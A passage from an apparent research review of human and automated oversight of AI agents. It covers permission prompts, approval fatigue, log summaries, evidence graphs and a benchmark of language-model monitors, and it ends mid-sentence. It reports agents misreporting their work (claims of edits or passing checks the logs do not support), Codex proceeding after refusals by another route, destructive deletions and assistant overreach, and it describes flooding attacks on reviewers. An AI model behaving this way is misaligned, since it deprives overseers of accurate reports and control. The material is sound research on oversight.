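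A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This pattern is plausible because one success may be enough to restore trust, and some participants in the earlier interviews said that a failure had prompted them to check. But the group with a task in between had only six people, and different tasks appeared in different positions. Overall, participants fixed silent defects after a visible failure about as often as those before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

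### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Reviewers can also watch an agent as it works. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight. In the supervised tasks, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator that showed its plan as text on one side and its actions on the other. They could pause the recording, let it continue or skip the rest.

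Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often on ten of the sites, equally often on four and less often on two. With supervision, avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes and from 45% to 82% for confusingly worded questions, but fell from 40% to 25% for sites that made registration look compulsory. Each percentage is based on about a dozen people or fewer, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

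The improvement may be only partly due to the human supervisors. When Operator worked alone on the same sites, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five cases. Supervisors also tended to end a task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, which protected them from manipulations they had not identified. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative slightly more often when supervising (66% of cases) than when working alone (59%). Several had looked only at the product the agent selected and ignored the rest of the page.

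Eight participants described switching between the agent's plan and its actions on the display, and often missed an action while doing so. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed that it had bought the cheapest product. An interface can evidently give people too much to follow and still leave out information they want. But the experiment compares supervising with doing the task, so it can't show which change to the display would have helped.

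### The missing experiment on grouping

A non-exhaustive search of the research literature found no experiment testing how grouping commands in a log affects whether reviewers find errors. Such an experiment would show two groups of reviewers the same run, which contains a known error. One group would see "Ran 6 shell commands", which opens on a click, and the other would see the six commands. Everything else would stay the same, including the layout, the colours, the final report and the time available. Both groups would also need to review runs without errors, because otherwise a group that rejected every run would get a perfect score.

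The closest experiment found is in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026). They built VibeTrace, a tool that turns the log of the coding agent OpenCode into a graph. Each card in the graph represents one stage of the work, and its small icons represent individual actions. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, such as where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Each person saw five excerpts in OpenCode's normal terminal display and five as graphs, and two versions of the questionnaire swapped which excerpts appeared in which format.

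Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the graph and 76% with the terminal log. They took 44 seconds with the graph and 100 seconds with the log. Both differences are statistically clear. The underlying sessions were the same, so something about the display must have caused them.

It is impossible to say which feature of the graph helped. The graph grouped the actions, but it also replaced text with icons, drew arrows between dependent steps, sized the icons by duration and marked failed actions in red. If a question asks where an error occurred and one icon is red, the colour may be most of what helps participants answer. It would not help in the invented clean-up run, since `rm -rf build .cache runs` finished successfully and would get an ordinary icon. The questions also told participants that there was something to find, which an overseer reading a reassuring report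 doesn't know. Yan and colleagues also tested their own tool, on excerpts that they had chosen.

The controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues has the same difficulty, because they introduced the ticks, the list of assumptions, the links and the highlights together. For example, the list of assumptions could have exposed some errors while the false ticks concealed others, which would also produce an average effect near zero. Separating these effects would require testing the interface with the list but without the ticks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, but the researchers in that study varied how people took part in the run rather than how much they saw.

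Reviewers can't spot a harmful step from a grouped line that would look the same without it, so experiments would mainly have to measure how often people use the distinguishing detail when they have it. The studies above suggest that they often don't. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers when they had a complete trace, and 28 of 71 silent defects when they had the complete code. If reviewers of shell commands were similar, ungrouping the line would raise their chance of catching the deletion from very low to perhaps a half. That would easily justify a longer line, but the estimate is a guess, because looking up aquarium prices and reading shell commands are different skills.

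Grouping could also improve detection if it clears away routine steps and leaves reviewers more attention for the rest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a survey of ways to support oversight, makes a related case for batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together so that the user can judge related actions side by side. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss of detail presumably depends on the grouping rule, so it would take several experiments to find out which rules help.

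### Whether more detail would have helped

In a few of these cases, reviewers missed the error because they didn't see enough. One participant saw three items in the log but would have needed to see the cart to catch the error, and supervisors had to guess why Operator chose a product because they weren't given the reason.

In most cases, however, the detail was available. Participants in all three Magentic-UI studies had access to the full trace, and those who reviewed code could read every line. Nine of the twelve participants in the first Magentic-UI study complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long or repetitive, or didn't correspond to meaningful steps. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point. In the third study, five people found the amount of material to verify overwhelming, even with links and highlights to guide them. Several practitioners interviewed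 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that at work they skip or give up on the reasoning that agents display because there is too much to read.

This is decent evidence that adding detail isn't enough, but it doesn't prove that detail does harm. Complaints about length show that people dislike reading long traces, but people can dislike a display that helps them. Eight participants in the second Magentic-UI study ranked the formats by how well they would support checking, and the full trace came first on average, although it came last in overall preference among all twelve participants. None of these experiments varied the length of the same trace to find when reviewers began to miss more errors.

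The kind of detail probably matters more than the amount. Participants particularly valued the lists of assumptions, and two of them used the lists to find errors. An assumption such as "the family does not live in Washington State" takes up one line, and a reader who lives there can see at once that it is wrong. Most participants in the first study had missed that assumption in the full trace. But when an answer came with few assumptions or none, two participants in the third study suspected that the overview had left some out.

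## What happens when people must follow or approve every step

The most detailed way to show someone what an agent is doing is to stop before every tool call, display the command and wait for a yes or no. In the invented clean-up run, the researcher would see `rm -rf build .cache runs` on its own while `runs` still existed, and refusing it would save six weeks of results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues for this much detail because someone who approves only a high-level plan can't catch an error in the arguments of a single call. The agent also has to ask before doing anything irreversible, since a prompt shown afterward only notifies the person of what has happened.

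The researcher would also have to answer 59 other prompts, nearly all about reading files, renaming modules and running tests. At five seconds each, the 60 prompts take five minutes, which is little time to spend protecting six weeks of work. But the prompts appear at unpredictable times, so the researcher has to stay at the screen for the whole run. By call 41, the researcher will have answered 40 requests, possibly without seeing anything wrong.

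### What developers read when they have the choice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents every day. The developers first limited what the agent could do, planned the work with it and reviewed the output afterwards, but rarely watched it run. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. When they did open a log, they mostly glanced at it. They tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

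One developer gave a practical reason not to watch an agent work. Redirecting it mid-run didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If restarting is the only remedy, developers lose little by waiting for the result, unless the agent does something irreversible in the meantime.

Of all their work, the interviewees talked most about reviewing the output, and they had found ways to shorten the review. The last column of this table is an interpretation, not a finding from the interviews.

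| Shortcut | What the developer does | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The plan stands for the work | Reads the plan and skips the steps | The agent departs from the plan |
| Passing tests stand for correct code | Reads the test results | No test covers the fault |
| A glance is enough | Skims summaries, file lists and method names | The fault looks ordinary |
| Trust in unfamiliar areas | Accepts an approach they can't judge | The approach is wrong |

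The clean-up run would pass the first three checks because the plan includes removing unused files, the tests succeed, and a command that deletes build folders looks normal at a glance. Checking against the plan is also less reliable than it sounds, since coding agents often abandon steps they had planned.

A person can read everything and still be unable to judge it. One developer reviewed every line of a feature before releasing it, but it was written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said the lines "looked legit" but admitted they were no judge of Go.

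The same people could be very thorough. One read and approved every line of code in a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked, but another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design didn't matter.

Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced, heavy users of agents, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The researchers recorded what these developers said about their habits but didn't observe them at work. The participants also gave agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch. Someone responsible for a run of several hours has more reason to follow it, but also has far more to read.

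In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed only four engineers, who each used the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. Three read the agent's plan carefully. Once the agent started work, two looked away from the laptop, and another made the remark that gave the paper its title. In a survey afterwards, which they answered without access to the code, none knew how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

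Catalan and colleagues suspect that the volume of text made people stop paying attention. This is plausible, but they tested only one display, so they can't show that a shorter one would have worked better. People also don't need to know the number of functions to tell whether a spreadsheet is correct. One participant noticed inconsistencies in the output and kept prompting until the agent fixed them, which is decent oversight of a task whose result is easy to check.

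### Routine consent

A permission prompt is harder to ignore than a log because the agent doesn't continue until someone answers, but that person can answer without reading it carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and a fifth said they approved by default.

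One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. An interviewee who read each request before deciding called it exhausting.

This drift happens because someone who has approved 40 harmless requests has good grounds to expect the next one to be harmless too. Reading each request takes a few seconds and helps only in the rare case when the request is bad, so the habit of clicking "allow" works nearly every time. Research on security warnings has found the same effect, known as habituation, in which people give a warning less attention the more often they have seen it. Call 41 would be easy to approve without a close look because it looks so much like a routine deletion.

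Refusing an agent's requests can also achieve little. One interviewee turned down several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach complied with the refusals.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that too many requests can make an agent less safe, because they use up the reviewer's limited attention. As an invented example, suppose one of an agent's 60 calls is harmful. A reviewer who is asked about all 60 refuses the harmful one 30% of the time. A filter that forwards only ten calls has a 70% chance of including the harmful one, and the less tired reviewer refuses it 80% of the time when it is included. Together, the filter and the reviewer stop it in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of runs. If the filter had only a 30% chance of forwarding the harmful call,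 they would stop it in 24% of runs, and asking about every call would be safer. The paper also warns of flooding attacks, in which an attacker triggers many harmless requests to tire the reviewer before the harmful one arrives.

### What a high approval rate can show

*Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier source's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and treats it as a sign of approval fatigue. But we can't infer much about users' attention from this figure without knowing how many of the requests should have been refused.

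Let $b$ be the share of requests that are bad, $d$ the share of bad requests that users refuse, and $f$ the share of good requests that they refuse by mistake. The share they approve is

$$A = (1-b)(1-f) + b(1-d)$$

A perfect reviewer and one who reads nothing can have the same approval rate, $A$. If 7% of requests are bad and a user refuses exactly those, $A$ is 93%. $A$ is also 93% for a user who refuses 7% of requests at random without reading any, though this user misses 93% of the bad ones on average.

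To estimate $d$, researchers need requests that they know are bad. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) included such requests, and participants who approved every action individually refused 59.6% of the bad requests and 5.9% of the good ones. If Claude Code users refused requests at those rates, they would approve 93% overall when only about 2% of requests were bad. The 93% figure is therefore compatible with users catching about 60% of bad requests. Claude Code users may catch fewer, because nearly two in five requests in the experiment were bad, and people probably pay less attention when bad requests are rare.

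### Standing rules and the decisions they leave open

Yan studied whether people could avoid constant prompts by writing rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of emails, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them (overreach), such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

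One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and sent ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

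| Measure | User approves every action | Model sorts first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-sorted group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

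Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent made a request. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

Selection explains at most part of the rule-writing group's high approval rate. People who chose "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it, but even if all the actions that never reached a prompt count as refusals, the group approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended, but the unadjusted gap was slightly larger among those assigned at random (25 points, though with only 16 rule-writers).

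The experiment can't show why people who had just asked to be consulted were so lenient when they were. Perhaps they felt that writing the rule was the part that required care. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much overreach they allowed.

Not everything this study counts as overreach is harmful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome from a human assistant. No real money or data was at risk. A stricter test is whether people approved actions they had ruled out themselves. In 56 cases, a participant was prompted to approve an action that they had said before the simulation the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. That is a large share, though some of the approvals may have been considered changes of mind.

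The first two groups make the more useful comparison for deciding how much detail to show. Sorting removed eight routine prompts and left all seven cases of overreach. If routine prompts crowd out attention, the second group should have blocked more overreach, but it blocked slightly less. This is weak evidence against approval fatigue, because the participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, and fatigue presumably builds up over days or weeks. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that people become more careful as soon as the routine prompts disappear.

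Outside the laboratory, rules would also depend on software to decide correctly which category a call belongs to. In a separate test, Yan simulated "never" rules using a language model that sorted tools by their names and descriptions. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The model sorted tools without using the arguments of individual calls, so a shell tool would get the same label whether the agent used it to delete `build` or `runs`.

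### Seeing a bad action and being able to correct it

Agents that operate a computer through its screen raise the same problem, because the user can join in at different points. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of dividing the work. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, the strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

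The two outcomes call for different remedies. A strategy can reduce exposure by keeping the agent away from risky actions, even if the user gets no better at spotting them. Correcting an action depends on whether the user recognises the problem and knows what should have happened. Yan's results only partly fit this distinction. The rule-writers faced fewer prompts about overreach (5.7 each instead of 7), but the permission design also seems to have changed how they answered.

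A primer from the research institute Data & Society, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, helps explain why approval can fall short. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, effective oversight requires people to know what the system can and can't do, observe its actions sufficiently, have meaningful control over them, and intervene in time. Step-by-step approval is strong on the last three, because the researcher sees call 41 and can refuse it before the files are gone.

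Requiring approval does much less to inform the person approving. A colleague standing in for the researcher could study the prompt for a minute and still approve the command, because it doesn't show what `runs` contains. The message "This deletes 300 files that have no other copy" would be easier to judge, but the software would have to find that out first. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly proposes that prompts should state whether and how an action can be undone.

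### Whether people match their checking to the stakes

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this skimming. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing agents erodes people's ability to do it well. People need practice to judge an agent's work, but the more the agent does, the less practice they get. Those who step in only occasionally also lose track of the situation, and then have to make difficult decisions at short notice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation. The paper adds that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers train later models on the approvals of people who weren't paying attention.

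Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from older forms of automation or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The paper cites signs that skill and attention declined in those settings, but a study that followed the same overseers of agents for months would be a much better test.

Dhanorkar and colleagues are more sympathetic, calling the developers' habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". The position paper partly agrees, accepting that shortcuts have a practical role, and the two papers share an author, Samir Passi. Both could be right if skimming is sensible for each individual request but slowly erodes the skill people need for unusual ones.

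A rough calculation shows why skimming can be sensible. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a careful reader catches half of the harmful ones. Reading is then worthwhile only if a harmful action would lose more than 10 / (0.001 × 0.5) = 20,000 seconds of work, or about five and a half hours. Opening the wrong source file rarely loses that much, but deleting `runs` loses six weeks. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to skim requests to read ordinary files and study requests to delete things.

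Many practitioners say they do roughly this. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. Yan's experiment offers some evidence that people also behave this way. Among participants who had to approve everything, 88% allowed the call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

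Yan's prompts, however, stated in plain language what the assistant would do and which data, recipient or amount was involved. It is often hard to tell from a shell command how much is at stake. Someone who looks closely at every deletion would probably stop at call 41, but might skim past `make clean` or the ordinary-looking configuration edits that destroyed user accounts in the case described earlier.

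People also become less careful for reasons unrelated to the stakes. One interviewee with three hours until a deadline said they wouldn't read anything and would release the code if it worked when they tested it. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, although deletions were just as permanent as before. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to notice a mistake.

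Self-reports can't show how well people match their checking to the risk. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). Interviews and surveys measure perceived oversight and collect people's recollections of what they did to check. In their coding experiment, most participants who missed a defect still felt confident, so it would be unwise to infer effective oversight from perceived oversight.

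There are many options between approving every call and reading only the final report. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled everything after it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* likewise suggests that people add most at decision points and when something unusual happens, but notes that nobody has established where the threshold for involving them should be. Software that asks for confirmation only at those moments has to recognise them. In the clean-up run, it would have to pick out call 41 from 59 others.

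## Finding the steps that matter in a complete log

Software can keep every log entry without displaying them all or asking the user to approve each call. It can show a short summary, with each line linked to the log entries it summarizes. It can also run a monitor, a program (often a language model) that reads the log and picks out steps for a person to check. Both designs keep the full log, so a reader who doubts the summary or the monitor's selection can look up the rest. However, they save reading only if they direct the reader to the entries that matter.

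### Links from a summary to the log

In a linked view, each line of the short account carries the identifiers of the log entries it stands for. For the invented clean-up run, it could look like this:

| Line | Log entries |
|---|---|
| Read the source files | 1–19 |
| Renamed modules | 20–37 |
| Removed old build output | 38–43 |
| Ran the tests | 44–58 |
| (No line refers to these) | 59, 60 |

Clicking the third line opens six commands, including `rm -rf build .cache runs`. The last row contains every log entry that the other rows don't link to, so software can easily generate it, and it ensures that a reader can reach every entry.

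The last row stays short only if a grouping rule produces the lines. If the lines come from the agent's self-report, most of the log ends up in that row, since the reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied left out about 91% of actions on average. A grouping rule also makes the identifiers more reliable, because the software builds each line from the entries cited in it. A model that writes a sentence first and then looks for supporting entries can cite the wrong ones.

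Links make lines easier to open, but the reader still has to work out which one to open. This may be one reason why participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study caught no more wrong answers with the linked list of requirements and assumptions than with the ordinary trace.

### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

An agent's claim about an action, such as "I renamed `utils.py`", can link to the call that renamed the file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that a claim about an outcome, such as "All tests pass", needs a link to the call that verified it. They suggest that interfaces mark outcome claims that have no such call in the log.

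That mark would help in the clean-up run, where the agent reported, "I cleaned up build artefacts and temporary files." The clean-up can be traced to call 41. But the agent also claimed to have deleted only artefacts and temporary files, and if it never looked inside `runs`, no log entry verifies that. A note such as "no check found" would give the researcher a reason to open the line.

Some claims contain numbers that nobody can check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports of "modified 39 files" and "added 62 new tests" in sessions whose logs showed only a few edits and a commit. An interface could also mark such claims.

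It's harder to decide whether a check fits the claim. A test run at call 30 is weak evidence about code the agent edited at call 45. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe an agent that had to confirm that a program could reach an outside service. It ran four quick checks, which all passed, and it reported success. However, the program had answered the checks with a stored response and sent no live request. As with the push to the wrong repository described earlier, a link from the claim would have led to a real, successful log entry.

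### A graph from claims to evidence

Several research tools now connect an agent's claims to its log. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe one that runs alongside an unmodified agent, in their case Codex, and doesn't ask the agent to explain itself. It works in five steps:

1. Hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at fixed moments such as before and after a tool call, record events and copy the session's transcript. The transcript is the authority, since hooks can miss some calls.
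2. A program sorts the transcript into "trace records", such as messages, tool calls and results. It lists any rows it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them.
3. A language model groups these records into "evidence nodes", for example a command together with its output. Files, plots and code changes get their own nodes.
4. The model groups the evidence nodes into "workflow nodes", which are phases such as planning, inspecting, executing, validating and claiming.
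5. The model draws labelled arrows between nodes. "Produces" connects a command to the file it made, "checked by" connects a change to the test that examined it, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim. Three other labels mark inputs, context and influence.

A reviewer starts from a claim in the final report and follows the arrows back to the evidence. In one demonstration, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a Python graph library, to find the shortest route that passes through certain points in a given order. The first version passed its tests. Codex then looked up how the library's other functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final report mentioned only one passing run, but the graph of Codex's steps showed the two runs separately, so a reviewer could see that the first had tested the route and the second had tested the safeguard.

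In the other demonstration, Codex analysed air-quality readings. Its first script crashed because it needed a software package that wasn't installed. The graph linked the final report to the plot and tables, and linked those to the crash, the repair and the successful second run. It also showed a table of missing readings beside the results, so a reviewer could judge whether the data supported them.

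These examples show that the design works on real sessions, but they're weak evidence that it helps reviewers. Kim and colleagues chose both tasks, and they didn't measure whether people found more errors or how often the arrows were right. They say that everything above the trace records is the model's interpretation and may be wrong or vary between attempts. A missing "checked by" arrow could mean that the agent skipped a check or that the model left out a check that happened. A reviewer can investigate using the interface's record of how the model built the graph, but this requires more reading.

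Reviewers who start from a report's claims can also miss steps that the report leaves out. If the report on the clean-up run had mentioned only the renamed modules, no claim would have led the reviewer to call 41. To find it, the reviewer would also have had to browse the phases or look through the entries that no claim refers to.

### Views computed from the log

In most agents, the log is a by-product that the software writes while the real state of the work sits elsewhere. An event-sourced system reverses this. It stores only the events, in order, and computes everything else from them. If $e_n$ is the $n$th event and $S_n$ the state after it, then

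$$S_n = f(S_{n-1}, e_n)$$

where $f$ is a fixed rule for updating the state. Anyone with the log and the rule can rebuild the state at any point in the run.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents a system of this kind, ActiveGraph. Each logged event has an identifier, a type, its content, a time, the component that produced it and usually a pointer to the event that caused it. In the demonstration, the system researches three companies as possible investments and logs 671 events, including 103 requests to a language model. One resulting claim is that a company's quarterly revenue grew by 28%. A reader can trace this claim to the component that created it, the model request behind it, and the document and evidence it is based on.

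Language models can answer the same question differently, so ActiveGraph stores every response with a hash of the request. When someone replays the run, the system looks up the stored responses instead of calling the model again. A strict mode compares the replay with the original event by event and stops at the first difference.

The main benefit of a complete log for display detail is that designers can change the view later. Suppose a team learns from the loss of `runs` that it should have grouped commands by folder. It can apply the new rule to last month's logs and look for similar deletions, which it couldn't do if it had kept only summaries.

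A view computed from the log can still leave out important steps. The summary "Ran 6 shell commands" is computed from the log too, and it always leaves out the deletion. ActiveGraph's log, like other tool-call logs, would presumably not list each file that a script deletes. Nakajima does not claim that ActiveGraph improves an agent's accuracy, and the demonstration used stored responses. Even this small example produced more events than most people would read, so a reader would still need help finding the important ones.

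### How AgentMonBench tests monitors

A monitor can give that help only if it identifies the decisions that matter. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test this in software engineering, using three sets of 100 cases each.

SpecGAP tests whether a monitor notices choices that the instructions left open. The researchers took detailed task documents with matching code and deleted 484 important requirements, four or five from most documents. They left the code unchanged, and the monitor has to find the rules that are in the code but no longer in the document. One such rule is how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, a choice that can reverse the models' ranking.

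SilentSwap changes the code and leaves the document as it is. In each case, the researchers altered five documented behaviours in ways that the project's own tests didn't detect. For example, the altered code might accept answers with a similar meaning where the document required an exact match. The researchers wrote a test for each change and ran it on four versions of the code: with no changes, with only that change, with only the other four, and with all five. The test had to fail on the two versions that contained its change and pass on the other two.

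FeedbackTrace comes closest to the task of reading an action log. It uses real SWE-chat sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Each session is cut off just before the objection, so the monitor has to find the disputed decision without seeing the complaint. In one example, an agent cleaning up a session deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep. The correct answer consists of the decision, its effect, what the user should confirm, and one or two log entries that prove it.

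Language models drafted much of this material and people reviewed it. Two reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the final answers in each set. Finding the right log entries was not routine, even with hindsight. In FeedbackTrace, the model that drafted the answers was given the developer's objection, yet reviewers changed its choice of entries in 36 of 100 sessions.

### From evidence to a graph

Sun and colleagues also propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), a way to prepare the material for a monitor. Unlike LEDGER, EBG uses fixed rules and no language model to build its graph, so the same log always produces the same graph.

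The program first divides the material into pieces of evidence, each with an identifier and its original location. In a session log, a piece is either a paragraph of the agent's messages or a tool call with its result. The program then combines the pieces into behaviours. A behaviour in a log consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did, and what the agent reported. In code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result, such as "if the answer is blank, skip it, and return the average of the rest".

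Behaviours that belong to the same task, or to the same function in the code, form a scope. A relation connects two scopes when one function calls another or passes data to it, or when a task follows an earlier task or refers to it. For a log, the monitor then receives all the behaviours sorted by task, with the latest task marked as current. For code, the program ranks the files by how well they match the document. The monitor chooses which files to read, and the program adds directly connected functions.

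This should help most in a long session with many requests, where the demand, the action and the report may be far apart. It would probably do little for the clean-up run, because the researcher made only one request. All 60 calls would belong to the same task, so call 41 would still be hard to find among them.

### What the scores mean

All nine scores run from 0 to 1. Two language models judged six of them, and the table and results below use the average of the two models' scores. A program calculated the other three, LF1, LS and EHR.

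| Test set | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 (SF1) | Whether the monitor found the missing rules without adding wrong ones |
| SpecGAP | Question Quality (QQ) | Whether its questions to the user would settle the rules it found |
| SpecGAP | Localization F1 (LF1) | Whether it cited the right code |
| SilentSwap | Localization Correctness (LC) | 1 if it located all five changes, 0.5 for three or four, 0 for fewer |
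| SilentSwap | Change Correctness (CC) | 1 if it explained all five changes, 0.5 for four, 0 for fewer |
| SilentSwap | Localization Score (LS) | Average overlap between the cited lines and the changed lines |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification Point Alignment (VPA) | 1 if it described the right decision in full, 0.5 in part, 0 if not |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence Support Score (ESS) | 1 if the cited entries prove the decision, 0.5 if they only help, 0 if they don't |
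| FeedbackTrace | Evidence Hit Rate (EHR) | Share of sessions in which it cited at least one of the right entries |

SF1 works like the $F_1$ score described earlier, but gives half marks for findings that are half right. Suppose five rules are missing, and the monitor reports four findings, of which one is right, one is half right and two are wrong. The monitor earns 1.5 marks. Precision is 1.5/4 = 0.375, recall is 1.5/5 = 0.3, and SF1 is 2 × 0.375 × 0.3 / 0.675 = 0.33.

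The steps in LC and CC make them strict measures. A monitor that explains three of the five changes in every case gets a CC of 0, so a CC of 0.6 is better than it looks.

### Results for eight models

Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors, with the original material and with EBG. Each cell gives the score without the graph, then with it.

| Monitor | SF1 | LS | VPA | EHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
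| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
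| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

The graph helped all eight models find the relevant lines of code and log entries, but it was less reliable at helping them understand what they found. Sol located the changed code much better with the graph, but its CC score stayed at 0.598. Terra cited a correct log entry in more sessions, but its VPA fell slightly and its ESS fell from 0.588 to 0.565. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got slightly worse at identifying missing rules and asked worse questions about them.

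Some of these differences are tiny, such as Terra's drop in VPA, which is half a mark in 100 sessions. Sun and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so agreement between the models is better evidence than any single row, although all the models read the same sessions.

The highest VPA on real sessions was 0.518, for GLM-5.3 with the graph. This score includes half marks, and the system fully identified fewer than half of the decisions. In an analysis of the failures, one judge's count put the number fully identified at 45 out of 100, and the other's put it at 34.

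Long logs were harder for monitors too. For three of the models, the average EHR without the graph was 0.667 in the shortest third of sessions and 0.422 in the longest third. With the graph, the average in the longest third rose to 0.530. In every failed FeedbackTrace case that the researchers examined, the graph had kept the right log entries in view. Like many of the people in the experiments described earlier, the models had the information but did not identify it as important.

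A partly structured log can be worse than one with no added structure. GLM-5.3's VPA fell by 0.110 when the researchers kept the tasks but stopped grouping evidence into behaviours, and by 0.115 when they kept the behaviours but removed the tasks and relations. Both versions scored below the plain chronological log. This didn't happen with the other two models tested, so it isn't a general rule, but it is a good reason to compare any new grouping with the raw log.

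Six of the eight models ran with their reasoning mode off and the other two had it set to low, so these scores probably understate what the models can do. But the test was easier than real monitoring because the researchers told the monitor that every session contained a decision worth raising, and they had excluded sessions in which they found more than one.

Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test with three of the models, in which half of the sessions contained nothing worth raising. GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 54% of the sessions that had something worth raising and 16% of those that didn't. Kimi K3 flagged 58% and 30%, and Luna flagged 94% and 84%.

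Real sessions may contain such decisions less often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions do:

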